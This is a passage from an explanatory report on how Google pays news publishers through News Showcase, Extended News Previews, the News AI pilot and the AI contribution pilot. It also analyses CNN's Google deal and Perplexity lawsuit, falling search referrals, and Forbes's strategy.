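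Audio briefings are probably riskier than overviews, because a script may combine several articles and the hosts' conversation gives the model more chances to add an opinion or mix up sources. Spoken errors are also harder to check against the original, though a transcript would help. Android Authority's *Google News could soon give you a convenient new way* (2026) found a working but unreleased transcript button in the app's code in March.

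## How Google pays publishers

Google runs at least four schemes that pay news publishers. People often confuse them because their names are similar and one publisher can belong to several. They differ mainly in what Google pays for. News Showcase, Extended News Previews and the News AI pilot pay for permission to show or use a publisher's work, while the AI contribution pilot pays only when Google decides that a page has influenced an AI answer.

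| Scheme | What Google pays for | Who takes part | Known sums | What a publisher can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Showcase | Panels of a publisher's stories | More than 2,800 partners in 33 countries | At least $1 billion in total since 2020 | That the agreed fee arrives |
| Extended News Previews | Longer previews in Search | More than 5,500 European publications | None | How often its pages appear in Search |
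| News AI pilot | Enhanced content rights and special delivery | More than 400 publications | None | Undisclosed |
| AI contribution pilot | Content that contributes "significantly" to an AI answer | About 100 publishers, not all of them in news | From under $1,000 over several months to more than $1 million a year | A monthly total |

### The older fees for display

According to Ponsford, Google had paid publishers at least $1 billion through News Showcase by December 2025. The money is notionally for visibility in Google News, but Ponsford says many people see it as a goodwill or lobbying measure.

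Spread over the five years since the launch, $1 billion comes to about $200 million a year, or roughly $70,000 for each of today's partners. This average is crude, because Showcase had fewer partners in its early years and Google presumably pays a national daily much more than a local weekly. But it gives some idea of what a typical publisher would lose if Google ended its older annual fee, as The Information's source expected. The worldwide cost of Showcase would be less than 1 percent of what Google makes from online advertising in the UK alone, which is at least £20 billion a year by Ponsford's figures.

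Google created Extended News Previews to comply with Article 15 of the EU's copyright directive. It signs agreements with individual publishers and with collecting societies, which license work for many rights holders at once. In March 2025 the scheme covered 4,400 publications in 24 EU countries, according to *EU 2025 Report on the value of news content* (Liu, 2025). The total had passed 5,500 by the time of Erickson's post, dated 18 June 2026 on Google's *Latest news* page.

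Erickson also wrote that these payments cover press content shown in Search's generative AI features. European publishers in the scheme therefore already receive some money in connection with AI Overviews. This seems inconsistent with Google's evidence to British lawmakers in January, after which Digiday concluded that the company still would not treat AI Overviews as a use of journalism that calls for payment. The two accounts could both be true if Google pays European publishers for the extracts readers see, but not for using their articles to write the rest of the answer.

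Neither Erickson nor Liu gives a fee or a formula. But Liu, a director of economics at Google, tried to measure what European journalism is worth to the company, partly to guide its negotiations with publishers. From 14 November 2024 to 31 January 2025, Google hid 13,409 European press domains from 1 percent of its users in eight EU countries and compared them with another 1 percent who saw the usual results.

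In the last four weeks, the number of daily web search users fell by 0.77 percent in the group without European news. Search advertising revenue did not measurably change. Revenue from the Discover feed fell by 2 percent, but Discover brings in only a modest part of Google's income. Liu estimated that revenue across all of Google's properties fell by 0.03 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a loss of 0.49 percent to a gain of 0.43 percent.

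There are good reasons not to conclude from this result that a fair price for the articles is close to zero, even if a fair price is whatever Google would lose without them. The interval allows for a loss of $4.9 million a year for every $1 billion that Google earns in these countries after costs, and that would be a significant sum for a newspaper. Google also left other sites in place, and clicks moved to YouTube, Wikipedia and Infobae, the Argentine news site that later became one of the first partners in the News AI pilot. The test therefore measured how well Google could replace one group of publishers for eleven weeks, while everyone else's search results stayed normal. It also measured advertising, whereas the newer schemes pay for the use of articles in AI features.

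### What the News AI pilot pays

The amounts Google pays publishers in the News AI pilot are undisclosed, as is the formula for calculating them. Newtalk's *Google推AI新聞計畫 CNN等400多家媒體授權內容* (2026), a Chinese-language version of the Reuters story, confirms only that Google pays the participating news organisations licence fees. When the Financial Times joined in February, Tobitt (2026) wrote in *Google promises ‘more focused deals’ with news publishers as FT joins AI* only that the deals were "believed to involve cash payments". Neither Tobitt nor Reuters gives a range, even from an unnamed source.

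Google pays for rights and delivery, which suggests a fee agreed in advance rather than a payment for each summary or listener. But the contracts may differ. Sulina Connal of Google told the February conference that the company was "testing different deals and different approaches to deals".

Google seems unlikely to be paying publishers a share of advertising revenue for the features shown so far. They run in Google News, which generated no advertising revenue as of March 2025, according to Liu's report. Unless that has changed, there is no revenue to share. The fee more likely reflects what Google thinks the rights are worth for developing AI products, or what it takes to get a publisher to sign.

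A publisher already in News Showcase would normally treat its old fee as the minimum for a new deal, since few companies would grant broader rights for less money. The reported plan to end an older fee would make that minimum harder to defend. A publisher that expects to lose $70,000 either way might accept $60,000 for the new rights, an offer it would have rejected a year earlier.

A publisher can easily check that it has received the right fixed fee, but finding out how much Google uses its articles is harder. On 3 June 2026, Google added reports to Search Console that show how often a site's pages appear in AI features in Search and Discover (Google, *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console*, 2026). Article overviews and audio briefings are in Google News, so a partner would need separate figures from Google to know how many people had read or heard them.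 Those figures matter most at renewal, when the publisher has to decide whether the fee was too low.

### How the AI contribution pilot works

In October 2024, a Google spokesperson said the company would not share advertising revenue with publishers cited in AI Overviews (Fortune, 2024). About a year later, Google began testing a way to pay some of them, called the AI contribution pilot. The pilot ties payments to AI Overviews, AI Mode and the Gemini app, though Google still has not declared the payments a share of advertising revenue.

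Barry Schwartz, who runs the trade site Search Engine Roundtable, spotted signs of the pilot in Search Console in April 2026. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search Console Testing Paying Publishers For Use Of Content In AI*, later published parts of its help document, which Digiday had obtained. Together with the reporting of Davies and Guaglione (2026), in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*, they show how a site goes from invitation to payment:

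1. Google approaches a publisher. Davies and Guaglione found that it had contacted at least dozens, many of them outside the news business, and that the offer appealed more to small and mid-sized publishers than to large ones.
2. The publisher opts in through Search Console by accepting the programme's terms. It can update its payment details there, and can cancel at any time.
3. Google's AI products answer users' questions, and Google judges whether the publisher's pages contributed "significantly" to each answer.
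4. Google credits earnings for the pages that pass this test. The publisher sees a monthly figure in Search Console, with some history but no explanation of how Google arrived at it.
5. Google transfers the money to the publisher's bank account. The transfer can differ from the displayed earnings because of tax or a minimum payment threshold.

A publisher's payment depends almost entirely on what Google counts as a contribution. According to the help document, Google considers only the stage at which web content can influence the answer. If the system writes an answer first and then uses a page to confirm a fact or links to it, Google pays the publisher nothing for that use.

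This makes citations a poor indicator of earnings. If someone asks Gemini how to repair a particular 1970s camera and it writes its instructions from a hobbyist's guide, the hobbyist may earn something. If it then adds a link to a magazine article containing the same advice, the magazine may get a visitor, but it isn't paid. The two sources could look equally important to the person reading the answer.

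Google has not explained how it measures significance, and reasonable methods can give very different results. Suppose that two newspapers report the same fact and an AI answer relies on it. If Google measured how much worse the answer would be without each newspaper, each would score zero because the other would still supply the fact. Google could also divide the credit among everyone who supplied the fact, which would give each newspaper half. Economists often divide credit using a formula called the Shapley value, which averages what each contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could have arrived.

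Either method would favour a page with few competitors over one of forty reports on the same court ruling. The early results fit this. *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that subjects with a keen niche audience and little competing coverage, such as anime and gaming, tend to earn more. If the pattern holds, the scheme will pay newspapers little for routine coverage of national events, but it might pay well for an exclusive investigation or the only report of a council meeting if enough people ask about it.

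### What participants have earned

Almost everything the public knows about the payouts comes from one article, The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*. Others, including Abu-Fadel and the technology site Ars Technica, have repeated its numbers but not independently confirmed them. The article's key passages appear in Schwartz (2026), *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue In AI Contribution*.

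The Information's sources described four levels of payment:

- For several small to midsize blogs and websites, the payments came to less than 0.1 percent of their advertising revenue.
- Some smaller sites had earned less than $1,000 over several months.
- One publisher had earned about $50,000 to $60,000 since joining a few months earlier, and said this was not much of its business.
- One early participant was earning more than $1 million a year, a larger slice of its revenue.

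Schwartz's summary merges two of these, which makes it seem that a publisher with a $1 million deal earned under $1,000. The passage Schwartz quotes treats them as separate.

The 0.1 percent figure compares the payments with the websites' own advertising revenue, not Google's. The Information gave it as an upper limit, though retellings often say "roughly 0.1 percent", and Google has not promised anyone that share. At exactly 0.1 percent, a site with $10 million in advertising revenue would receive $10,000, and a site with $500,000 would receive $500.

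At 0.1 percent, a participant would need $1 billion in advertising revenue to earn $1 million, and few publishers are that big. The early participant must be getting a much higher ratio than that, perhaps because its pages answer questions that few other sites cover. The publisher with $50,000 to $60,000 is also doing better than the total suggests. If it joined three or four months before it spoke to The Information, it was on course for $150,000 to $240,000 a year.

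Google's total spending on the pilot is probably small. Even if the other 99 or so participants averaged $60,000 a year, which seems generous given how many reported far less, the total would be about $7 million. Going by the rough average above, Google spends nearly 30 times as much on News Showcase. The pilot total is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because a few more participants on the scale of the early one would change it considerably.

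### How the sums compare with other AI companies' fees

Davies and Guaglione point out that Google has avoided the large lump sums that OpenAI and other rivals have paid major publishers. In May 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's five-year agreement with News Corp, the Journal's owner, could be worth more than $250 million, partly in credits for OpenAI's products. In July 2025, the Journal reported that Amazon would pay the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. These figures come from press reports, and newer contracts may be priced quite differently.

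News Corp's deal with OpenAI would average about $50 million a year, roughly 50 times the largest reported payout from the AI contribution pilot. However, News Corp sold access to many large newspapers at once, while the pilot includes small blogs that OpenAI would not have negotiated with. The fees in Google's own News AI pilot would be a fairer comparison, but they are secret.

Microsoft has tried something closer to Google's contribution scheme. In November 2025, Neil Vogel, the chief executive of the American magazine publisher People Inc., described its agreement with Microsoft as a pay-per-use arrangement and contrasted it with People Inc.'s "all-you-can-eat" deal with OpenAI. Google is therefore not alone in paying by use, although use is easier to measure than the significance of a publisher's contribution.

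### Who carries the risk

A fixed fee and a contribution payment can be worth the same on average but expose a publisher to very different risks. Suppose, hypothetically, that Google offers a newspaper either $120,000 a year or 2 cents for every AI answer to which the newspaper's reporting contributes significantly. Both sides expect 6 million such answers a year, which would also bring the newspaper $120,000.

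| What happens | Qualifying answers | Fixed fee | Contribution payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The year goes as expected | 6 million | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| An election doubles demand for the paper's reporting | 12 million | $120,000 | $240,000 |
| Google tightens its definition of "significantly" | 1.5 million | $120,000 | $30,000 |

Under the fixed fee, Google may overpay for material that few people want, or the newspaper may sell it too cheaply. The contribution payment varies with use, so Google pays little for material it hardly uses and the newspaper earns more if demand rises.

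The last row of the table shows what happens if Google changes the rule for counting questions, even if people ask just as many about the newspaper's stories. Google could have the same effect without changing the rule, for example by designing its system to draw on ten sources per answer instead of three, so that each page matters less. The newspaper can't protect itself from this by writing better articles. Most of its costs are fixed, and it has to pay its reporters before it learns what their work has earned, so a fee agreed in advance lets it decide how many to employ.

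For small sites, accepting terms for a contribution payment in Search Console is much easier than negotiating a licence, which takes lawyers and some bargaining power. Google also has little reason to negotiate with a blog that a few thousand people read. A site that would otherwise get nothing may reasonably accept $400 to try the arrangement.

Publishers can cancel, but leaving the pilot would presumably end the payments without ending Google's use of their work, because AI Overviews can draw on websites that have no contract with Google. A publisher would need a separate control to end that use. It therefore has less bargaining power than a supplier who can withhold goods when the price falls.

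A contract could share the risk more evenly if Google guaranteed a newspaper, for example, $80,000 a year and paid extra for use above a set level. The newspaper could plan around the guarantee and still earn more in a year of heavy use. An outside auditor could check the usage count, which would make it harder for Google to alter it unnoticed. No one has reported such terms in either of Google's AI pilots.

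### "Black box" and "legal fig leaf"

Participants complain about the secrecy of the contribution scheme as much as about the money. "It's quite black box," an executive with knowledge of the programme told Davies and Guaglione. Slashdot's *Google Reportedly Tests Paying Publishers For AI Search Results* (2026) reproduces a passage from their article in which a participating publisher executive also wished that Google were more transparent, but hoped the scheme would set a precedent for paying publishers directly. Some participants told The Information that their payments rose or fell from month to month for no reason they could see.

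The new Search Console reports don't solve this. Suppose a site earns $200 one month and $120 the next, while its pages appear in AI features 100,000 times in each. Google may have lowered the value it puts on the site's work. Or the site may have earned most of its money in the Gemini app, which the Search and Discover reports do not cover, and people may have asked Gemini fewer questions about its subjects. More of the second month's appearances may also have been links added after the answer was written. The publisher can't tell from its earnings and appearance counts which of these happened.

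Google's secrecy is partly defensible, because if it published its exact payment formula, some sites would fill the web with pages written to trigger payments, much as they already write pages to rise in search results. The Information found that some participants want to learn which content Google's AI favours and adapt their work to it. But Google could show how much each page had earned, and in which product, without revealing the whole formula. One participating executive told The Information that Google currently uses the content and decides for itself what it is worth.

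Davies and Guaglione attribute the "legal fig leaf" charge to unnamed critics, who say Google pays publishers small sums so that it can tell courts and regulators it compensates them, while the payments are too low to change much for either side. Low payouts could also become a benchmark if a court ever had to price the use of articles in AI answers.

The payments might equally hurt Google in court. When American courts weigh a fair use defence, they consider harm to the market for the work, and that harm can be easier to show if publishers already sell licences. If Google only wanted to protect itself in court, it might have preferred to pay nobody. The small sums and secret formula are consistent with the critics' account, but also with an ordinary early test, and nothing published so far establishes Google's motive.

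Google told Davies and Guaglione that the pilot is an early test of ways to pay for good material, and that the payments are in addition to the visitors and tools publishers already get from Google. Calling it an early test is a reasonable answer to complaints about the size of the payouts, since a test need not pay what a finished product would. But that doesn't explain why participants can't see how Google measures their work. Google also pointed to Erickson's post of 18 June, which describes the pilot in one sentence and gives no rates.

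A week after that post, Google set out its wider position in a policy paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026). Much of the paper is a proposal for an industry-funded body to set safety standards for the most advanced AI models. One page covers copyright and what Google calls "the AI value exchange".

On that page, Google compares training on public web pages to an art student taking inspiration from a gallery, and calls such training "non-expressive", a term from copyright law. Google then writes that AI companies should recognise rights holders' wish for "beneficial pathways", and gives two examples of its own efforts, the AI contribution pilot and a set of deals for specialised non-public material. The News AI pilot is not among the policy paper's examples. In its data deals, Google gives priority to science, mathematics and learning, according to its undated page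 *Partnerships to improve our AI products*.

Google writes in its paper that it is "exploring" new models of partnership and value exchange, which is more cautious than Press Gazette's headline, in which Google accepted the need for a "new value exchange". Google does not commit to a minimum payment, a method of valuation or an outside check on its figures. It presents the payments as voluntary and considers its use of publishers' content lawful without them.

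The reactions Brooker collected were mostly wary. Steve Wilson-Beales, a search and content consultant, expected publishers to be disappointed because the paper leaves them to opt out. Barry Adams, who founded a conference on search for news publishers, welcomed Google's acceptance of some regulation but thought it would be foolish to follow its recommendations exactly. He also suspected that an American oversight body would make it harder for groups such as SPUR to get the most for their members' content. SPUR is a coalition that sets standards for AI licensing, and its members include the Guardian and the Financial Times. Both newspapers have signed separate, confidential agreements with Google, so their coalition partners may not know what price Google has accepted.

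## CNN's agreement with Google

CNN announced its agreement with Google on 15 October 2026, the same day Google posted about the 400 publications. CNN described a "strategic multi-year partnership" in which it grants Google enhanced content rights. Google will use those rights for experimental features in its products, and the companies will explore how generative AI can bring CNN more engaged audiences.

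Sam Felix, CNN's senior vice president for strategic partnerships and business development, said CNN made the deal because it opens new ways for people to reach CNN's journalism and because CNN is "being compensated for the delivery and use of our unique intellectual property". Felix also said that generative AI had changed how people find information, and that Google's tools would help CNN look for new audiences.

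CNN did not disclose the financial terms of the deal, which Google products it covers, or whether Google may train models on CNN's work, according to *CNN Strikes Multiyear AI Content Deal With Google* (Katz, 2026). The term "multi-year" does not specify how long the deal lasts. The press release's phrase "Google products" could include Search and Gemini as well as Google News, but it may just be typical press-release vagueness.

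Some of the coverage is more definite about training than CNN was. Keys (2026), in *Google signs AI licensing partnership with CNN*, reports CNN as saying it will give Google access to its content to train AI programs and features. The summary attached to a column by Katz (2026), *AI Is Paying for News, but at What Price?*, also describes the deal as letting AI train on CNN's work. But in a news report four days before the column, Katz listed training rights among the things CNN had not disclosed. Journalists often use "train" loosely for anything an AI system does with text, so these descriptions add little to what CNN said.

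It is also unclear which of CNN's material Google gets. The agreement almost certainly covers written articles, because article overviews summarise them. Whether it covers video is a much bigger question for a television network. CNN has been broadcasting since 1980, and much of its old footage has probably never been on the open web, which would put it among the archives that Google told British lawmakers it was willing to pay for. CNN publishes its programme transcripts on an open website, however, and Google maintains that it may train on open pages without paying.

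CNN Newsource, which supplies footage and reports to other broadcasters, would be harder to license. Local stations contribute some of the footage, so CNN might need their permission before selling it to Google.

### The new owner

Reuters calls the agreement CNN's first partnership since Paramount Skydance completed its purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, and notes that David Ellison, the chief executive, wants the combined company to be a technology-driven media business. Ellison probably inherited a nearly finished agreement and let it go ahead. The purchase closed only nine days before the announcement, which left very little time to negotiate a multi-year contract, and American competition law restricts a buyer from running the other company's business before closing. CNN had also made AI deals under its previous owner.

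In a letter to shareholders on 9 November, Skydance (2026), as the combined company is now called, promised to build "the most technologically capable media company". It plans a single technology platform for streaming, live and traditional television, which has little to do with licensing articles to another company. Skydance does not mention CNN or the Google agreement in the letter's opening highlights or three strategic goals, and under the goal for television it describes a portfolio "anchored by CBS in the U.S."

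The agreement may be too small to feature there. Skydance aims to gain at least $6 billion a year in savings and extra income from the merger within three years. It also has $87 billion in gross debt, according to EconoTimes' *Skydance Reports $87 Billion in Gross Debt After Warner Acquisition* (2026). Skydance therefore has good reason to accept money for reporting that CNN has already paid to produce, even if the sum is tiny for a group of its size.

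CNN has published no results from the partnership. On 28 October, CNN (2026) reported "notable growth and audience engagement across platforms" a year after launching its All Access subscription, but the Google deal, then two weeks old, would have been too recent to affect that. CNN's journalists do not appear to have commented publicly as a group on the agreement.

### What the fee could mean for CNN

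For years, CNN's owners combined its results with those of other networks, until Warner Bros. Discovery published projections for CNN in a securities filing in January 2026. The company projected that CNN would take in $1.8 billion in 2026 and make about $600 million before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, a common measure of operating profit. It expected revenue to rise to $2.2 billion by 2030, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *How profitable is CNN?* (2026). That would only match CNN's 2021 revenue, before adjusting for inflation.

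CNN's projected growth depends on new products. Warner Bros. Discovery expected CNN's core revenue to shrink by about 4 percent a year and its "new platform revenue" to reach $600 million by 2030, according to TheWrap's *CNN Projected to Hit $1.8 Billion in Revenue*. CNN started charging for some online articles in 2024. A year later it added streaming video to the subscription, which became All Access. TheWrap does not report whether the new platform figure includes income from AI companies.

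Google's fee is secret, but prices from other deals give a rough idea of how much it could matter to CNN. The table compares three possible annual fees with the projections for 2026, on the assumption that CNN would spend almost nothing to earn the fee and keep nearly all of it as profit.

| Annual fee | Where the figure comes from | Share of CNN's revenue | Share of CNN's operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|
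| $1 million | The largest reported payout in Google's AI contribution pilot, as a minimum | 0.06% | 0.2% |
| $20 million | The low end of Amazon's reported payments to the New York Times | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| $50 million | The yearly average of OpenAI's reported deal with News Corp | 2.8% | 8.3% |

The last row is probably too generous for a single network. Dataconomy's *Google now wants to pay publishers for their content* (2025) puts Google's earlier licence agreement with the discussion site Reddit at $60 million. Even if Google paid CNN that much every year, it would add only about 3 percent to the network's revenue.

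A 4 percent decline from $1.8 billion is roughly $70 million, so none of these fees would make up for one year of the expected fall in CNN's older business, let alone four. Still, $20 million would help, because almost all of it would be profit. If each subscription brought in $70 a year, CNN would need about 286,000 more subscribers to raise the same amount, and it would have to spend money finding and keeping them.

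CNN could lose money on the deal if AI summaries satisfy so many would-be subscribers that the lost subscription revenue exceeds the fee. Nobody outside the two companies can estimate that loss, and the companies may not be able to either while the features are experimental.

These projections may also be optimistic. When Warner Bros. Discovery published them, it planned to sell its studios to Netflix and put CNN and its other cable networks into a separate company, so it needed to convince shareholders that this company would be worth something. Paramount, which was bidding for the whole group, considered those assets "essentially worthless", as TheWrap put it. Both sides were arguing over the price, and Paramount eventually acquired CNN.

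### Meta, Perplexity and the protection of intellectual property

CNN says the Google agreement fits an AI strategy that "ensures the safeguarding of its intellectual property", and that it is talking to other "responsible industry players". Sicurella notes that Meta confirmed in December 2025 that it was working with CNN, Fox News, USA Today and others to bring their reporting into its chatbot's answers to questions about the news. The purpose of the Meta deal is clearer than that of the Google agreement because Meta named the product and the kind of question.

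A third deal, with Perplexity, failed and led to the only lawsuit that CNN appears to have brought against an AI company. Perplexity runs a chatbot that searches the web and writes answers from what it finds. A term sheet between the two companies took effect on 1 October 2025 and gave them sixty days to agree a full contract. Perplexity would have paid for access to CNN's paywalled material on behalf of users of Comet Plus, a service connected to its web browser. According to CNN's *Complaint* (2026), the talks failed over several issues, including limits on how Perplexity could use CNN's work in its answers. The companies ended the term sheet on 24 November.

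CNN wrote to Perplexity on 10 December, demanding that it stop using CNN's content and trademarks. CNN says Perplexity never replied. On 28 May 2026, CNN sued in federal court in New York, alleging that Perplexity had copied more than 17,000 stories, videos, images and other works. CNN alleges that Perplexity used them to build a search index and supply its models with text, and that its answers sometimes reproduced CNN's work nearly word for word. CNN also claims that Perplexity misused its trademarks, in part by telling users they could pay for an upgrade that included CNN's premium content, when no such upgrade existed.

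The figure of 17,000 probably reflects the number of works CNN can sue over, rather than the number of copies found in Perplexity's systems. CNN owns registered copyrights in just over 17,000 works, and American law generally requires registration before an owner can sue.

Perplexity's chief communications officer, Jesse Dwyer, told reporters, "You can't copyright facts" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). That is correct, but it doesn't answer the allegation that Perplexity also copied CNN's wording. Perplexity has since asked the judge to significantly narrow the case, arguing that it can't be liable for automated responses to users' prompts (Law360, *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*).

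Knobbe Martens' *How CNN's Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against Perplexity AI* argues that the failed negotiations could defeat a fair use defence, because Perplexity allegedly sought a licence, failed to get one and used the work anyway. That seems too strong, since the US Supreme Court wrote in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), a case about a rap parody, that being refused permission does not count against fair use. The talks are probably more useful to CNN as evidence of a market for such licences, and the Google agreement adds another paying customer to that market.

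CNN can therefore sue Perplexity and sign with Google without contradicting itself. When the suit began, a CNN spokesperson said that commercial operators "can and must pay" to use journalism, and Google is paying. But CNN says it requires more than payment. According to the complaint, it licenses content only on "narrowly tailored terms" with explicit guardrails, controls where and for how long its work appears, and requires licensees to use specific channels instead of scraping its sites.

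The Google agreement meets some of these conditions. CNN receives money, the partnership presumably has an end date, and Felix's mention of "delivery" suggests an agreed channel. The phrase "experimental features in Google products" is too broad to show whether the terms are narrow. Katz argues in the column that being paid for journalism doesn't necessarily give a publisher more control over how readers find it. A contract could give CNN that control, for example by requiring CNN's approval for each new feature, but CNN has not mentioned such a term.

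In the complaint, CNN also says it lets search engines use its content only to show it in "traditional search results". In return, it expects them to send people to CNN and not to use its work to keep those people "within their own search ecosystem". CNN did not name Google in that passage, but Google's AI Overviews arguably do what it objects to. By its own standard, CNN seems to have had a grievance against Google less than five months before it announced the partnership.

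The new contract might resolve that grievance by permitting the use, or through a promise not to sue like the one Ponsford reports in the British offers. Or it might not cover AI Overviews at all, and pay CNN only for the experiments in Google News. In that case, the agreement would protect much less of CNN's intellectual property than CNN's statement implies.

CNN's refusal to give Perplexity looser terms is some evidence that it takes limits seriously, although the account of the talks is CNN's own. But CNN gave up fairly little by refusing. Perplexity had about 22 million active users in November 2025, according to the complaint, or roughly 1 percent of the audience for AI Overviews. CNN would have had much more to lose by walking away from Google.

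## Why publishers sign: lost traffic and value beyond the click

Publishers joined the pilot while search engines were sending them fewer readers, as Reuters noted. With each lost visit, a publisher loses advertising income, a possible subscriber, and information about the reader, such as which subjects they follow and how often they come back.

Publishers use that information to sell subscriptions. In late 2025, Forbes launched a paywall that uses AI to choose the best moment to ask a reader to subscribe, for example after two, three or four articles (Tobitt, 2025, *How Forbes CEO Sherry Phillips is responding to Google challenge*). Someone who gets a fact from Forbes through an AI answer instead of opening an article doesn't see that request.

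### How far referrals have fallen

Google Search sent publishers worldwide about a third less traffic in 2025, though losses varied by brand, according to Chartbeat data reported by Tobitt. Chartbeat's software runs on publishers' own pages and records where each visitor came from, so its figures are counts of visits rather than estimates. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford University, used the same data in its forecasts for 2026 and said it covered more than 2,500 news sites.

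The comparison ran from November 2024, the month of an American presidential election, to November 2025. People look for news more than usual during an election month, so some of the decline would probably have happened without AI answers.

The Association of Online Publishers, a British trade body, found a somewhat slower decline. Google referrals to eight major UK publishing groups fell by 7.1 percent in one quarter, and the association projected that at this pace they would halve by the third quarter of 2027, according to Abu-Fadel. The same pace would mean a fall of about 25 percent over a year.

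The projected date depends on a starting point that Abu-Fadel does not give. If referrals lose 7.1 percent of what remains each quarter, they take about 9.4 quarters to halve. To halve by the third quarter of 2027, they must have started falling in the first half of 2025. If they started falling in the second quarter of 2026 instead, they would be only 31 percent lower by the projected date.

The association may have used a simpler method, subtracting the same number of visits every quarter. Seven falls of 7.1 percent of the original total add up to almost exactly half, which would put the starting point at the end of 2025. Either way, the projection extends one quarter's change over about two years, and an election, a war or a change in how Google ranks sites can make a single quarter unusual.

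These counts don't show how much of the decline AI answers caused. A Pew Research Center study comes closer because it compared searches with and without AI summaries. Pew tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, and 18 percent of their 68,879 Google searches produced a summary. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of searches with a summary and 15 percent of those without. They were also more likely to stop browsing after seeing a summary.

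Users rarely clicked on the links inside the summaries. MediaPost reported that they did so 0.5 percent of the time, while Pew's own figure was 1 percent.

Pew did not randomly assign who saw a summary. Google shows summaries more often when someone types a full question, and people with a simple question may click less anyway, so the summaries probably caused only part of the difference.

The drop from 15 percent to 8 percent is a 47 percent decline, within the range of 34.5 to 54.6 percent that PPC Land's *Google tests AI article summaries for select publishers amid traffic concerns* gives for searches where an AI Overview appears. These percentages don't apply to all of a publisher's search traffic, because many searches produce no AI answer.

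They also make it hard to blame AI Overviews for the whole of Chartbeat's figure. If an AI answer cuts clicks by 47 percent, AI answers would have to appear on about 70 percent of the searches that lead to news sites to cause a fall of a third. In March 2025 they appeared on 18 percent of searches in general. They have spread since, but other causes probably contributed to the fall, including the end of the election and people asking chatbots things they used to ask Google.

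### Google's claim that the total has not fallen

Google disputes that it is sending less traffic. Arun Venkataraman, who leads its research partnerships with the news industry, said in London on 12 February 2026 that overall referrals from Search "have actually not decreased", based on Google's internal data. He said the visits were going to a wider range of sites, including "emerging news sources", and that charts like Chartbeat's covered a limited number of publishers or a particular market. Tobitt quotes no figures from the internal data.

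Google and Chartbeat could both be right. Suppose Google sends 100 million visits a month to news sites, half of them to the established publishers in Chartbeat's sample. If those publishers lose a third of their visits, other sites have to grow from 50 million to about 67 million to keep the total the same. But if the established publishers started with 90 million, the other sites would have to grow from 10 million to 40 million. Google's explanation is much easier to believe in the first case, but only Google knows which case is closer to the truth.

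Another possible explanation is that Venkataraman's "overall" referrals from Search include visits to shops, forums and recipe sites. The total could then hold steady while news sites as a group lost readers.

The total could also stay the same because people search more. By Pew's figures, 100 searches without AI summaries would lead to about 15 clicks. If 18 of those searches had a summary, and the summaries caused the whole difference that Pew found, there would be about 14 clicks. Google would need about 9 percent more searches to send as many visits as before. If half of all searches had a summary, it would need about 30 percent more.

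Google could settle most of this by publishing monthly clicks from Search to all news sites, with separate totals for large, small and new publishers. The figures would need to start before AI Overviews launched in the United States in May 2024. Venkataraman is right if total clicks to news sites have held steady while the large publishers' share has shrunk.

Isolating the effect of AI Overviews on traffic would take an experiment. Google could hide them from a random 1 percent of users and compare how often the two groups click through to news sites. It can do this, since it hid the European press from 1 percent of its users for Liu's study.

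Britain's Competition and Markets Authority said in January 2026 that Google should give publishers "clear and detailed metrics" on how people engage with their work in AI Overviews, including how often they click through. The next month, Sulina Connal of Google told publishers that the company had heard them "loud and clear" on the need for more information. These metrics would help each publisher measure its own position, but no one could use them to test Google's claim about the total unless a great many publishers pooled them.

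Most of the partners Google has named are established titles. Google's own explanation suggests that publishers of this kind are losing visits, so even if Google is right about the total, they have the same reason to look for other income.

### Forbes and value beyond the click

A publisher can benefit from being named in an AI answer even if nobody clicks on it. The mention may make people more likely to trust the brand, seek it out later or buy something else from it. Forbes is a useful example because it has lost a lot of traffic and makes money in several ways that don't depend on page views.

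Forbes.com had 75.4 million visits in October 2025, 59 percent fewer than a year earlier, according to figures Tobitt cites from the analytics company Similarweb. It fell from the 14th biggest English-language news website in the world in December 2024 to the 29th. These figures cover visits from all sources, not just Google.

Sherry Phillips, the chief executive of Forbes, blamed the decline on AI Overviews, but they probably explain only part of it. In November 2024, Google tightened its rules against publishers that use their search ranking to promote product reviews and similar material from outside companies, and Forbes was among the sites that lost visibility. Both explanations involve Google, and if Google caused the whole decline, it must have been supplying at least 59 percent of Forbes's visits a year earlier.

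Phillips's example was Forbes's list of the world's richest people. Someone who wanted to know who was first used to click through to Forbes, which showed them advertisements. An AI Overview can give the name directly. Phillips said Forbes was losing both the advertising and "that attribution", meaning credit for the answer.

Forbes had already sold that kind of credit to Amazon. Under a small deal, Amazon's voice assistant Alexa can answer a question about the richest person with a phrase such as "According to Forbes". The listener has nothing to click, so Forbes gets only the fee and the mention.

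A mention in an AI answer is worth more to Forbes than to most newspapers, because sponsors and licensees pay partly for a famous name, and a mention can help keep the name famous without sending anyone to the website. Phillips said income from automated advertising was down, while events, branded content and licensing were "pretty steady". Forbes licenses its name to 43 editions around the world and runs a members' club in Madrid. It also turned its list of top internet creators into a two-day event in Los Angeles, which Walmart sponsored.

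This argument has two weaknesses. Neither Phillips nor Tobitt gives figures for how many people attend an event, or how much more a sponsor pays, because an AI system mentioned Forbes. Forbes also became famous partly by reaching a mass audience, and it is unclear how long a brand can benefit from that fame after most of its audience has gone.

Phillips gave this interview 11 months before Google named Forbes as a partner. At the time, Forbes blocked AI companies' crawlers and was one of 14 publishers suing the Canadian company Cohere. Its only AI deal was the one with Amazon. "You're coming into our store and taking what has been ours," Phillips said of AI companies. Phillips said Forbes had no other partnerships because it wanted to take care of its own business and build up its data first.

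Phillips also said that Forbes was earning money from its communities on other platforms "so we're not Google dependent or search dependent". The pilot could make Forbes less dependent on search if its fee is steadier than search traffic. But Forbes would still depend on Google, which would decide whether to renew the contract as well as how many readers to send. Forbes does not disclose specific financial information, so outsiders can't tell how much of its income depends on Google.

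### Why the Financial Times, Reach and others joined

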